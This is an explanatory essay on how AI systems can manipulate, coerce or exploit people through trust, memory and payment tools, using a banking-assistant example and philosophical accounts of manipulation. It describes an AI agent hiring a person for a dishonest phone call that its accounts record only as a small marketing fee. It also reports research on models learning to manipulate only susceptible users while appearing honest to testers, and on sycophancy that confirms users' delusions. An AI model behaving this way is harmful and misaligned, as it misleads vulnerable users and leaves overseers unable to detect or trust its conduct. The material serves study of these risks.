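# Manipulation and Coercive Control by AI through Trust, Relationships and Money

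## What are manipulation and coercion, and who can use them through an AI?

Manipulation and coercion are ways of getting people to act without giving them good reasons. A manipulator interferes with how someone thinks about a choice, and a coercer makes the consequences of refusing worse. AI systems that hold conversations, remember them and spend money can now use some forms of both, either on somebody's behalf or as a side effect of how their developers trained them.

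The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviews the evidence on AI risks, with advice from experts from more than 30 countries. It classes scams and political manipulation as malicious use, emotional dependence on chatbots as a risk to human autonomy, and an AI manipulating the people meant to oversee it as loss of control. In laboratory studies, AI systems often changed people's beliefs at least as well as non-expert humans did. In one study, conversations with an AI shifted beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for conversations with other people. Outside the laboratory, the report found many documented cases of AI manipulation but, as of February 2026, little systematic evidence that it was widespread or more effective than manipulation by humans.

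### What the words mean

Suppose a company sets up the AI assistant in its banking app to get customers' savings into one particular investment fund. One customer has £20,000 in a savings account. Whether the assistant manipulates or coerces that customer depends on how it tries to get the money into the fund.

*Rational persuasion* changes someone's mind with relevant facts and reasons that the person can examine. The assistant shows the fund's fees, its gains and its losses in bad years, and the commission the company earns. The user can check all of this and say no. The assistant should disclose the commission because rational persuasion requires the persuader to be open about its goals as well as to offer sound evidence, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026).

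*Manipulation* works by bypassing or corrupting a person's reasoning. The assistant might write that the offer closes at midnight when it has no closing date, or that a good parent would have done this years ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics. Most of them apply to the savings account with little change, such as exaggerating the advantages, stoking a fear, inducing guilt, or making someone doubt her own judgment so that she relies on the manipulator's. Bengio and colleagues define manipulation by the target's lack of full awareness or understanding. That fits the false deadline better than the guilt trip, since people usually notice when someone is trying to make them feel guilty. A definition in terms of reasoning covers both, though philosophers dispute every definition proposed so far. *An Elusive Concept* (2025),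 a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, raises the suspicion that no definition will ever succeed.

*Deception* means causing false beliefs, and Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. The assistant deceives the user if it writes that a government scheme guarantees the fund when no scheme does. Akbulut and colleagues also require that the deceiver act deliberately, which is hard to apply to a language model because nobody agrees on what one intends. Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by defining deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal. An observer can apply that test to what a system writes without first settling what goes on inside it.

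A manipulative message can also fail. The user may read the line about good parents and leave her money where it is. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure *propensity*, how often an AI uses manipulative tactics, separately from *efficacy*, how often its influence changes what people believe or do. In their experiments, with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. The researchers still regard the attempt itself as a harm, because it disrespects the person's ability to decide.

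*Inducement* gets someone to act by offering a benefit, such as £200 for moving the savings by Friday. *Coercion* gets someone to act by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. An assistant with access to the user's messages might threaten to forward an embarrassing one to her employer unless she moves the money. Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes offers from threats in this way, but the distinction leaves open what "worse off" should be measured against, and philosophers disagree about that. Manipulation and coercion also damage different parts of autonomy, which Bengio and colleagues split into authenticity (having values and motives that are really one's own) and agency (the freedom and ability to act on one's choices). The false deadline damages the user's authenticity. Under the threat, she still knows that the fund is a bad idea but is less free to act on that judgment, so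 the damage is to her agency.

*Exploitation* is taking unfair advantage of a person's need or weakness, even if the person agrees and gains something. Suppose a user's savings are locked for 90 days and she needs £3,000 by tomorrow to keep her flat. The assistant offers an instant loan, on condition that her savings go into the fund at three times the usual fee once the lock ends. The loan leaves her better off, and the assistant has neither lied to her nor threatened her, but the company has profited unfairly from her urgent need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives an older example from John Locke, who thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100.

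In the field of domestic abuse, *coercive control* is a lasting pattern of isolation, monitoring, rule-setting, intimidation and control of resources that takes away a person's freedom. Under the UK's *controlling or coercive behaviour statutory guidance*, no single incident amounts to coercive control. The abuser acts purposefully over time to make the other person subordinate or dependent. *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*, written by the Crown Prosecution Service for prosecutors in England and Wales, lists examples such as cutting someone off from friends, watching them with spyware, enforcing humiliating rules and threatening to publish private information. It also lists *economic abuse*, which means controlling, using up or sabotaging a person's money, work or property to gain power over them.

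In the banking app, such a pattern might build up over a year. The assistant discourages the user from discussing money with her sister. It asks her to explain each withdrawal. Later it releases her money only in weeks when she has kept to a budget it set, and warns her of penalties when she has not. Much of this could pass for prudent advice on any given day, and the CPS warns prosecutors that abusive incidents often look innocent in isolation. The British definitions assume that one individual controls another, so applying them to software needs to be justified.

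### Chatbots, companions and agents

A *chatbot* is a program that answers in ordinary language. Most now run on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text. On its own, a chatbot can only produce words.

An *AI companion* is a chatbot designed or used for friendship or romance. The definition includes use because many people confide in general-purpose chatbots. KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covers a survey by the JED Foundation, a mental health group, of 5,500 American schoolchildren aged 9 to 17. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or help with stress and loneliness. Bengio and colleagues also cite research on adults who started using a chatbot for work and then formed a relationship with it.

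The polling firm Gallup and Boston Children's Hospital surveyed an older group of 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had an AI companion, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). HeadTopics' *Over a Third of Gen Z-ers Rely on AI for Friendship* reports that those who used AI for company were more likely to be lonely. This doesn't prove that companions make people lonely, since lonely people may be more likely to look for one.

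An *AI agent* can answer questions and also take actions, such as sending messages or making payments. Bengio and colleagues add that it pursues goals with little or no human oversight. Until recently most agents could not spend much, but that is changing. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* describes a tool that lets OpenAI's agents buy things for their users. For now the user approves each purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, but OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance, by category, period or spending limit.

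Other companies give the agent its own account. Navoka has a bank account number, debit card and cryptocurrency wallets, and it can pay people as well as shops, according to The Paypers' *Wirex launches Navoka AI payments agent*. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that Ant International sells a comparable account to businesses. Actual use seems modest so far. Meta's Muse agent has more than 10 million users, but the delivery and ride companies DoorDash and Uber have seen relatively few orders from agents, according to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*.

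Such a system differs from an advertisement because it has memory, constant availability and payment tools. A leaflet for the fund reaches the user once, but an assistant with memory can draw on months of conversations, including what she wrote about her divorce, and it will answer her at two in the morning. If it can also make payments, she can approve the transfer with a fingerprint as soon as she agrees, without the few hours' delay in which she might have called her sister.

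It is uncertain how much memory adds to an AI's persuasiveness. Bengio and colleagues found that personalising messages made them about 3 percentage points more persuasive in some experiments and had little or no effect in others. They also found that people who interact with an AI for longer, and in more personal ways, tend to find it more persuasive. I infer that memory probably matters more for keeping a relationship going than for tailoring one message, though applying this to any single sales pitch would be speculative.

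These features also make the systems useful. Round-the-clock availability, for instance, is one of the main benefits of chatbots that help people manage depression. But usefulness builds *dependence*, which is how much a person needs what another party provides, given the alternatives available. It also raises the *cost of leaving*, which is what the person would lose in money, access, records or companionship by ending the relationship or service. A user who has kept five years of accounts in the banking app and talks to the assistant most evenings will put up with more from it than a new customer would.

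### Who uses the AI, and on whom

In the banking example, the AI influences its own user on behalf of the company that runs it. Bengio and colleagues note that many companies have begun to place sponsored content in chatbot conversations or to put AI sales agents on their websites. The company benefits, and so does any advertiser that pays it. The user may be mistaken only about who is paying for the advice, but that is enough to make her misjudge it. The company could stop this at any time by changing the assistant's instructions, and a regulator could force it to. The user can stop it only by leaving, and to do that she has to notice what is happening and accept whatever she loses by leaving.

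An AI can also steer its user without anyone at the company planning it. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may reward manipulation. People like to hear that they are right, so agreeable answers can score well whether or not they are true. One result is *sycophancy*, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. An assistant with this habit might praise the user's plan to put all £20,000 into one fund, even with no commission involved. The company may gain a returning customer, but its staff may be as unaware of the habit as she is. They would have to detect it before they could train it away, and monitoring for manipulation is difficult because manipulation has long been hard to define.

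A person can also use an AI to manipulate someone else. Suppose the user's nephew wants the £20,000. He has a chatbot write to her as a fund adviser who does not exist, or he clones her sister's voice and uses it to call her. He misleads her about both the fund and who is contacting her, then takes the money. She would probably not notice that the text or voice was AI-generated. In studies that Bengio and colleagues cite, people mistook text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation, and mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Newer models are unlikely to be easier to spot. Fraudsters have already used such impersonations to get executives to transfer millions, and abusive partners have used sexual deepfakes, particularly against women.

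The company behind the chatbot could block the nephew's requests or close his account. It can't do either if he runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on his own computer. Then only the user, her bank and perhaps her real sister could stop him.

Finally, an AI can pay or persuade people to act for it. An agent told to bring money into the fund, and given an account with a spending limit but no instructions about method, might advertise a small job: "Ring this number and describe how well your investment has done." Whoever takes the job becomes a *human agent of an AI*, a person who carries out an AI's requests towards others, whether for pay, out of conviction or under a false impression. The caller may believe that an ordinary marketing firm is hiring, while the user believes that she is hearing from a happy investor. The agent's owner may also be misinformed, if the accounts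 show only £15 for "marketing". The owner still profits, having asked for the result but not the method. If the system were pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, it could do the same without any human profiting. Bengio and colleagues suggest that agents could buy presents for their targets or blackmail them, but do not present these as reported cases.

Unlike the others, this arrangement depends on a caller who can refuse, but that helps only if the caller can see what the job is part of. The account holder and the payment company can also step in. Wirex checks each of Navoka's card payments against the user's limits on merchants, countries and daily spending, holds anything outside them for approval, and lets the user freeze the card. Those checks should catch a strange payee or a large sum, but a £15 fee for a dishonest phone call could pass all of them.

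## When does influence on a decision become manipulation or coercion?

Philosophers usually test theories of influence on single acts, because control that builds up over months raises problems of its own. Take the customer with £20,000 in savings again. Her bank has set up its assistant to move that money into one fund, and the assistant could go about it in five ways:

- (a) It sets out the fund's fees, its record (including the bad years) and the bank's commission.
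- (b) It writes that the offer closes at midnight, although there is no closing date.
- (c) It writes only true things about the fund but leaves out the commission, which is why it recommends this fund and not another.
- (d) It writes that the bank will freeze her current account unless she invests.
- (e) She cannot touch her savings for 90 days and her rent is due tomorrow. It offers her £1,000 in cash now if she agrees to put the savings into the fund for five years once she can, at a fee of 3% a year instead of the usual 1%.

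Few people would object to the evidence, but most would object to the other four, for reasons that vary from case to case. Philosophers disagree about which of the four are manipulation.

### Hidden, faulty or careless influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) describe two ways to influence a person's decision, which are to change her options or to change how she understands them. Persuasion and coercion both leave her able to see what is going on. Someone held at gunpoint understands her situation, and she is still the one who decides to hand over her wallet. A manipulator covertly influences her beliefs, desires, emotions or habits, and so takes away some of her authorship of the decision. Manipulators can do this by lying, but they can also use true statements, such as casually mentioning something a partner still feels guilty about during an argument.

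An obvious worry is that nobody is aware of everything that influences them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues think it need not, because a smoker can guess roughly who put the picture there and why. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to add the warnings so that smokers would drink instead, the influence would depend on the smoker making an assumption that is normally safe, and she could rightly feel manipulated. The hidden commission works in the same way if the customer assumes that the assistant picked the fund on its merits.

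The usual counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden is the open guilt trip. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. He hid nothing, yet it seems natural to call this manipulation. Susser and colleagues deny that it is. They argue that if Janice knew what her father was doing, then either she could not resist and he coerced her, or she could resist and acted on bad reasons. This position is consistent, but it implausibly implies that friends who parade martinis in front of someone who can't resist them have coerced her. It also leaves no word for the nagging and sulking that people often mean when they call a relative manipulative.

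Klenk's second objection is that if manipulation must stay hidden, a salesman has not manipulated a car buyer who sees through his flattery. Klenk thinks this requirement puts too much of the burden on victims and invites governments to educate customers when they should be restraining salesmen. Susser and colleagues partly answer this objection by focusing on manipulative *practices*, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A bank can engage in such practices whether or not a particular customer falls for them.

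Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, defines manipulation by what the manipulator tries to do to the other person's mind. In his view, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of these standards. The false deadline is meant to produce a false belief. Janice's father tries to make her feel more guilt than a holiday deserves, which is manipulation whether or not she notices.

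Plain pressure is harder for this account to explain. A teenager who nags until a parent buys a phone need not cause any false belief or misplaced emotion. In a 2025 book, Noggle replies that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement. He counts this as a mistake too, so he defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing either kind of mistake. It is not clear that this reply succeeds, because a parent might reasonably decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone, and would then be making no mistake.

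Klenk looks instead at how the influencer chose the method. On this account, someone acts manipulatively if he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and does not care whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing it. The test is whether he would have used the method even if it revealed no such reasons. A meditation app's daily reminder is not manipulative if the designers chose it to show users why they might want to meditate, but it is if they chose it simply to increase use of the app. Parents of small children are often manipulative by this standard too. They may care a great deal about whether the child has a reason to put her coat on, but still choose a method because it works, whether or not it shows her that reason.

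The main objection to Klenk's account is that it counts nearly everyone who sells anything as manipulative. A bakery that blows the smell of bread into the street, for example, is not trying to inform anyone. Klenk accepts that very many sales count as manipulative, but replies that manipulation is not wrong by definition, so whether a given case is wrong is a separate question. However, people mostly use the word to criticise, and a neutral definition leaves them to work out which cases deserve criticism.

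### Threats and baselines

Some pressure falls short of a threat, as when a patient takes a drug mainly because the doctor will be upset if he doesn't. Faden, Beauchamp and King used a case like this in 1986 to argue that some manipulation lies between persuasion and coercion. Determining where such manipulation ends and coercion begins requires an account of coercion.

Most recent work starts from an essay that Robert Nozick published in 1969. Going by the simplified list of Nozick's conditions in Scott Anderson's *Coercion*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the bank coerces the customer by threatening to freeze her account if and only if:

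1. the bank aims to stop her leaving her savings where they are;
2. it communicates a claim to her;
3. the claim is that if she leaves them there, the bank will do something that makes this less attractive to her than moving them;
4. she finds the claim credible;
5. she moves the savings;
6. part of her reason is to make the freeze less likely.

Under the fifth condition, the bank has not coerced a customer who ignores the threat, although some philosophers would still call the attempt coercive. The conditions do not require the bank to be able to carry out the threat. If the bank is bluffing and the customer gives in because she believes it, the bank has both coerced and deceived her.

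The third condition causes most of the difficulty, because an ordinary offer has the same form. If a bank pays a bonus only to customers who invest, it also makes leaving their savings alone less attractive than moving them. "Your money or your life" is a robber's threat, but a drug company could propose much the same thing and save someone. The standard solution is to compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, meaning how things would normally go. A robbery victim who keeps her purse gets hurt, which is worse than normal, whereas a customer who declines a package holiday goes without one, as she normally would.

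But "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In Nozick's best-known case, an owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is what ought to happen. Calling it a threat is surely right, and Nozick reaches that answer by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ.

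Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is now the usual starting point, always uses the moral baseline. On his account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than she ought to be, often because the proposer would violate her rights. It coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. Suppose a bank threatens to freeze a customer's current account without cause. If the account holds £40 and she keeps her salary elsewhere, the freeze would still wrong her, but she could reasonably refuse the bank's demand. If her rent comes out of that account, she probably has no reasonable choice but to comply.

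Nozick and Wertheimer agree about the slave, and about a freeze that would leave the customer unable to pay her rent. They disagree about favours. Suppose the bank has for years waived a monthly fee it is entitled to charge, and the assistant now tells her that the bank will start charging it unless she invests. She has come to expect the waiver and would like to keep it. On Nozick's test, losing it makes her worse off, so the bank has threatened her. On Wertheimer's test, she has no right to the waiver, so the bank has only offered to keep waiving the fee if she invests.

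Wertheimer's moral baseline seems better here, since otherwise a shop would count as threatening its customers whenever it attached a new condition to an old discount. But whether a proposal is a threat then depends on what the customer is entitled to. If the contract settles that, a bank can turn its threats into offers by drafting the contract in its own favour, so entitlement has to depend on more than the contract's terms. The moral baseline also ties coercion so closely to wrongdoing that it is awkward to describe the police as coercing people justly.

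### Offers to people who cannot refuse

The cash offer is not a threat on either test. If the customer refuses, she is still short of her rent, as she was before, and the bank had no duty to pay it. If she accepts, she gets £1,000 and pays about £2,000 in extra fees over the five years. She may be right to accept, since losing her flat could cost her more. The bank is still exploiting her, because it uses her lack of alternatives to take an unfair share of the gain.

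Some philosophers think that offers can also coerce. In *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), David Zimmerman holds that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, and that an offer can contribute to this. An employer might, for example, offer a destitute man on an island work for a pittance. If the employer merely found him there, this may be exploitation. If the employer has also been preventing anyone from building boats, Zimmerman considers the offer coercive, because he compares it with how the man would have fared without that interference. Anderson suspects that the dispute is largely verbal, since the man is coerced by the interference with the boats. Either way, it matters who locked the customer's savings and why. If the bank refused her a withdrawal she was entitled to and then offered her cash, it helped create the emergency it is profiting from.

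Joan McGregor thinks coercion need not depend on how the weaker party got into trouble. She counts it as coercion when a stronger party takes advantage of its influence over whether someone who depends on it suffers a serious loss. This view fits how the cash offer might feel to someone about to lose her flat. It also has the odd result that the bank could avoid coercing her by offering nothing, which would leave her worse off.

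### The five attempts compared

The table treats the bank as the one doing the influencing. The first three columns give verdicts on manipulation and the last two on coercion.

| What the assistant does | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Careless influence | Nozick's baseline | Wertheimer's entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Gives sound evidence | No | No | Only if the bank would have used anything that worked | No | No |
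| (b) Invents a deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| (c) Hides a commission | Yes | Yes, if she wrongly thinks the advice is impartial | Yes, if the bank did not care whether the pitch showed her reasons to invest | No | No |
| (d) Threatens to freeze her account | No, unless it is bluffing | No, unless it is bluffing or she acts against her better judgement | Yes, since coercion can be a form of manipulation | Yes, if she gives in | Yes, if the freeze would wrong her and she has no reasonable alternative |
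| (e) Offers cash for rent | Only if the bank hides something, such as why the offer came today | Only if panic distorts her judgement | Depends on why the bank chose cash | No | No, but it is exploitative |

The false deadline is clearly not coercion under either test. It may sound like a threat, but a customer who misses it loses only the chance to buy the fund.

People disagree more about the hidden commission, especially if the fund is the best one for the customer. Susser and colleagues would still call it manipulation. In their example, your friends know that you shouldn't drink tonight and that you worry about your weight, so they quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them. You make a better decision, but they have still meddled with it. On Noggle's account, hiding the commission is manipulation only if something is wrong with the customer's state of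 mind, but her belief that the fund suits her is true. The most likely fault is her trust in the assistant, which she might well withdraw if she knew about the commission.

One experiment suggests that people treat an influence differently once they know about it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than the beliefs of people without the interface. But the interface revealed and explained both tactics and incentives, so a bare notice such as "we earn commission" might have a much smaller effect.

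On Klenk's account, the bank can act manipulatively even when it gives the customer sound evidence. Suppose the bank tested hundreds of scripts and kept the honest one only because it sold best. The customer gets accurate facts, weighs them and invests. The bank still acted manipulatively, because it would have kept the false deadline if that had sold better. Calling this conversation manipulative seems harsh, but the bank's willingness to use whatever sells is a good reason to distrust its next script.

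Susser and colleagues' definition of coercion does not settle whether the cash offer is coercive. They treat giving someone an incentive she cannot resist as the same thing as removing all her acceptable alternatives, but the cash may be irresistible without removing any alternative she had before. Their Uber example is more helpful. They do not think the ride-hailing company manipulates drivers by telling them they are $10 short of earning $330, because drivers can see what the message is for. They would worry if Uber secretly timed such messages to drivers' bills. So the bank may be manipulating the customer as well as exploiting her if the assistant has read her messages and makes its offer the night before her rent is due, without telling her why.

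Barnhill advises identifying the feature of the influence that people object to, then asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. This practical advice is attractive given how much disagreement there is about what manipulation is. For example, a bank's compliance department can look for false deadlines without first settling on a definition.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

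Suppose a customer believes a false deadline for investing in a fund, invests, and doubles her money. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, she has suffered process harm without outcome harm. Process harm comes from the attempt to bypass her reasoning. They hold that manipulation always involves this harm, though other considerations can outweigh it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what she believes or does, and the change is bad for her. She could also lose money without process harm, if the fund fell after an honest pitch.

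Most philosophers agree that manipulation can be wrong even when it helps. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend may well be justified, but an honest way would have been better. It is less clear that manipulation always involves some wrong, since misdirection in a football match seems to wrong nobody. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation leaves its victims able to choose, and that romance often involves a good deal of it. Her examples are more persuasive when both people know roughly what they have agreed to, whereas someone checking her savings has not agreed to be manipulated.

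Akbulut and colleagues use propensity as a proxy for process harm and efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm. Efficacy is the looser proxy. A participant may change her mind because of a good argument in the same conversation, which is why the researchers call it "persuasive efficacy". They also could not ethically try to cause serious harm. A large change in belief is therefore a warning sign, but showing that people ended up worse off takes more evidence.

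Exploitation doesn't fit well under either manipulation or coercion. The customer who needs money for rent may reason clearly and be better off accepting the cash than refusing it. The wrong is that the two sides share the gain so unevenly. A test only for manipulative wording and bad decisions could miss it.

### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

So far a bank has chosen the tactics. Now suppose an algorithm tests thousands of messages, keeps the ones that bring in deposits, and ends up telling customers that the offer closes at midnight, a false deadline that nobody at the bank wrote.

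On the stricter accounts, the algorithm has manipulated someone only if it has intentions. Susser and colleagues count a hidden influence as manipulation only if someone meant to hide it. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's theory influencer-centred because it concerns what an agent intentionally does to another person's attitudes. In Noggle's original version, the manipulator must also be leading the victim away from what the manipulator regards as true or fitting, which a system with no view about what is true could not do.

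In ordinary life, people often call behavior manipulative even when nobody consciously planned to manipulate. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, which makes them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this. Marcia Baron thinks that aiming to get someone to do something while being reckless about the means is enough for manipulation. Small children can be manipulative when they are hardly old enough to form an elaborate plan.

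The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to apply the concept of manipulation to software. One could drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and conclude that software never manipulates. One could also say that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or look for a lack of care in how the system influences people or how its designers built it.

Klenk's account suits machines well because carelessness is easier to attribute to them than a wish to deceive. In 2021 Klenk suggested that machines might be unable in principle to influence people except carelessly, since most AI systems could not comprehend causality, let alone what it is for one thing to be a reason for another. That argument is weaker now that language models can set out the reasons for and against a fund when a customer asks. But a model that is good at giving reasons can still use a false deadline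 if its training rewarded it only for deposits. On Klenk's account, one has to ask why the system produced this message and not a more informative one.

Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests concentrating on influence that is not accidental, which seems a sensible place to draw the line. If a typing error adds a closing date to an investment offer for one afternoon, the customers who rush to invest have been unlucky. But if an algorithm keeps the error because deposits went up, the influence is no longer accidental, even though nobody planned it.

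Nozick's conditions for coercion raise the same difficulty, since the first requires the coercer to have an aim. But a customer who receives an automated threat to freeze her account has the same poor options whether or not anyone at the bank intended the threat, and she can't tell from the message on her phone whether anyone did.

The algorithm isn't to blame for any of this, but its designers may be, since they could have checked which messages it was keeping. A lack of intent no longer excuses the bank once its staff have read the logs, found the false deadline and left it running. The bank is then knowingly misleading its customers, and it is hard to argue that nobody meant to hide anything.

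## How does an AI gain a person's trust, and what can it do with it?

Most people begin to trust a general-purpose assistant because it has helped them, which is a good reason. Suppose the saver with £20,000 uses ChatGPT instead of her bank's assistant. She asks why her spreadsheet won't add up, and the formula it gives her works. A week later it explains a tax form correctly. By the time she asks whether her sister is jealous of her money, she has months of evidence that it is usually right, but none of that evidence is about her sister.

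People can come to trust an assistant on questions where they can check the answers, and then carry that trust over to questions where they can't. Suppose a woman uses an assistant for help with both a spreadsheet and her relationship with her sister. If it gives her a bad formula, she can see the wrong total the same afternoon. If it is wrong about her sister, she would find out much later, if at all. She may stop calling her sister, notice that her sister has become distant, and conclude that the assistant was right.

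### From useful answers to deference

There is some evidence that practical use of chatbots turns into personal use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, several of whom had started using the chatbot for something practical. In a complaint against OpenAI published by the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), Jacob Irwin, 30, alleges that ChatGPT went from writing code for him to acting as his life coach.

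An AI assistant's manner probably helps it gain trust. It apologises, makes jokes and asks how a user's hospital appointment went. When a friend asks this, the question is evidence of affection, because remembering takes some effort. Software with a memory can ask without that effort, but the question may feel much the same to the person reading it.

Everything the saver tells the assistant also makes its next answer fit her better and makes it harder for her to leave. Some people work hard to preserve this history. Sharma and colleagues found that some of the most attached users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude kept "memory files" recording the AI's name, their anniversary and their shared past, so that the relationship would survive from one session to the next.

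Then the assistant agrees with her. Because she has told it about the divorce and the row at Christmas, its agreement can feel like the opinion of someone who has looked into the matter. But it has only her side of the story, and it may have agreed mainly because of how its developer trained it.

The last step is deference, when the user asks the assistant for instructions and no longer asks for reasons. Sharma and colleagues grade deference on a scale. At the mild end, a user asks whether to send a message now. Further along, users write things like "you know better than me", and at the far end they hand over many decisions in several parts of their lives. Deference can be sensible, as it usually is with a doctor. It goes wrong when it leaves people with false beliefs or leads them to act against their own values.

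Many users surely never get past the spreadsheet, and the steps can come in a different order. Luettgau and colleagues found in a 2025 randomised trial that people readily followed an AI's personal advice, but that doing so didn't improve their well-being.

### Training on approval

An assistant can learn to flatter people from ratings, often indirectly. The developer uses the ratings to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict what people will like, and then trains the assistant to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. Most of these ratings record what someone thought of an answer soon after reading it. The saver, for example, can give a thumbs-up to advice about her sister well before acting on it.

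In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Some of these users approved of manipulative answers, such as ones that encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of the users were like this, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

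An example with invented numbers shows why training can produce this result. Suppose 98 users in 100 give an honest answer a score of 0.8 and a manipulative one 0.3, while the other two give the honest answer 0.5 and the manipulative one 1. A model that is always honest averages 0.794. One that always manipulates averages 0.314, so training would quickly eliminate that behavior. But a model that can tell the two groups apart, and manipulates only the two users who score manipulation higher, averages 0.804. Training pushes the model towards this even though the gain is tiny. A developer who tested the model on typical users would see only honest answers.

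That experiment is now two years old and used simulated people. A milder case involved real users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that its changes together had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Developers have since relied more on other material, such as examples generated from a written statement of how the model should behave, though according to Sharma and colleagues, human feedback still plays a central part.

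Sycophancy also affects how people treat each other. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even where the user described deceiving someone. The researchers also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got sycophantic answers became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again.

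This last result is the most worrying because it suggests that people can't easily protect themselves by choosing the better adviser. If the saver tried one assistant that took her side and another that asked what her sister might say, she would probably go back to the first. However, the experiments measured people's intentions shortly after a conversation, and an intention to apologise is not a very reliable sign that someone will.

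### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Experiments show what an assistant can do to recruited participants. To see how often something similar happens in ordinary use, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude models, not the researchers, read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest and wrote anonymous summaries of the patterns. On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

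The researchers call a person disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They looked for distortion of beliefs, value judgements and actions.

| Kind of distortion | What creates the potential | A severe case | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI could lead the user to false beliefs | It confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
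| Value judgement | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | She trusts only its ethical guidance | None found |
| Action | The user hands over decisions that depend on her values | She lets it decide in many parts of her life | 0.018% |

Of the three types of distortion, reality distortion was the one for which severe potential was most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two was rarer, but appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in the middle of a crisis. The more vulnerable users were, the more often their conversations also had the potential for distortion.

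The averages combine topics with very different rates. Software development made up about 40% of Claude use, and under 1% of those conversations had moderate or severe potential for any distortion. The figure was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health, and about 5% for society and culture.

The AI seldom distorted reality by inventing things. Most often it agreed, emphatically, with what the user already suspected. The next most common mechanism was false precision about things nobody could know. The favourite subject was what was going on in someone else's head, such as whether an ex-partner still cared. In the worst cases, users who suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them received replies such as "CONFIRMED", took each one as proof, and came back with a bigger theory. (The phrases in the summaries are illustrations, not users' exact words.)

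Little of this looks like manipulation, since the users sought agreement and the AI had nothing obvious to gain. It could still be manipulation on Klenk's account if the AI agreed because agreement had scored well in training, whether or not it gave users any reason to believe what they suspected.

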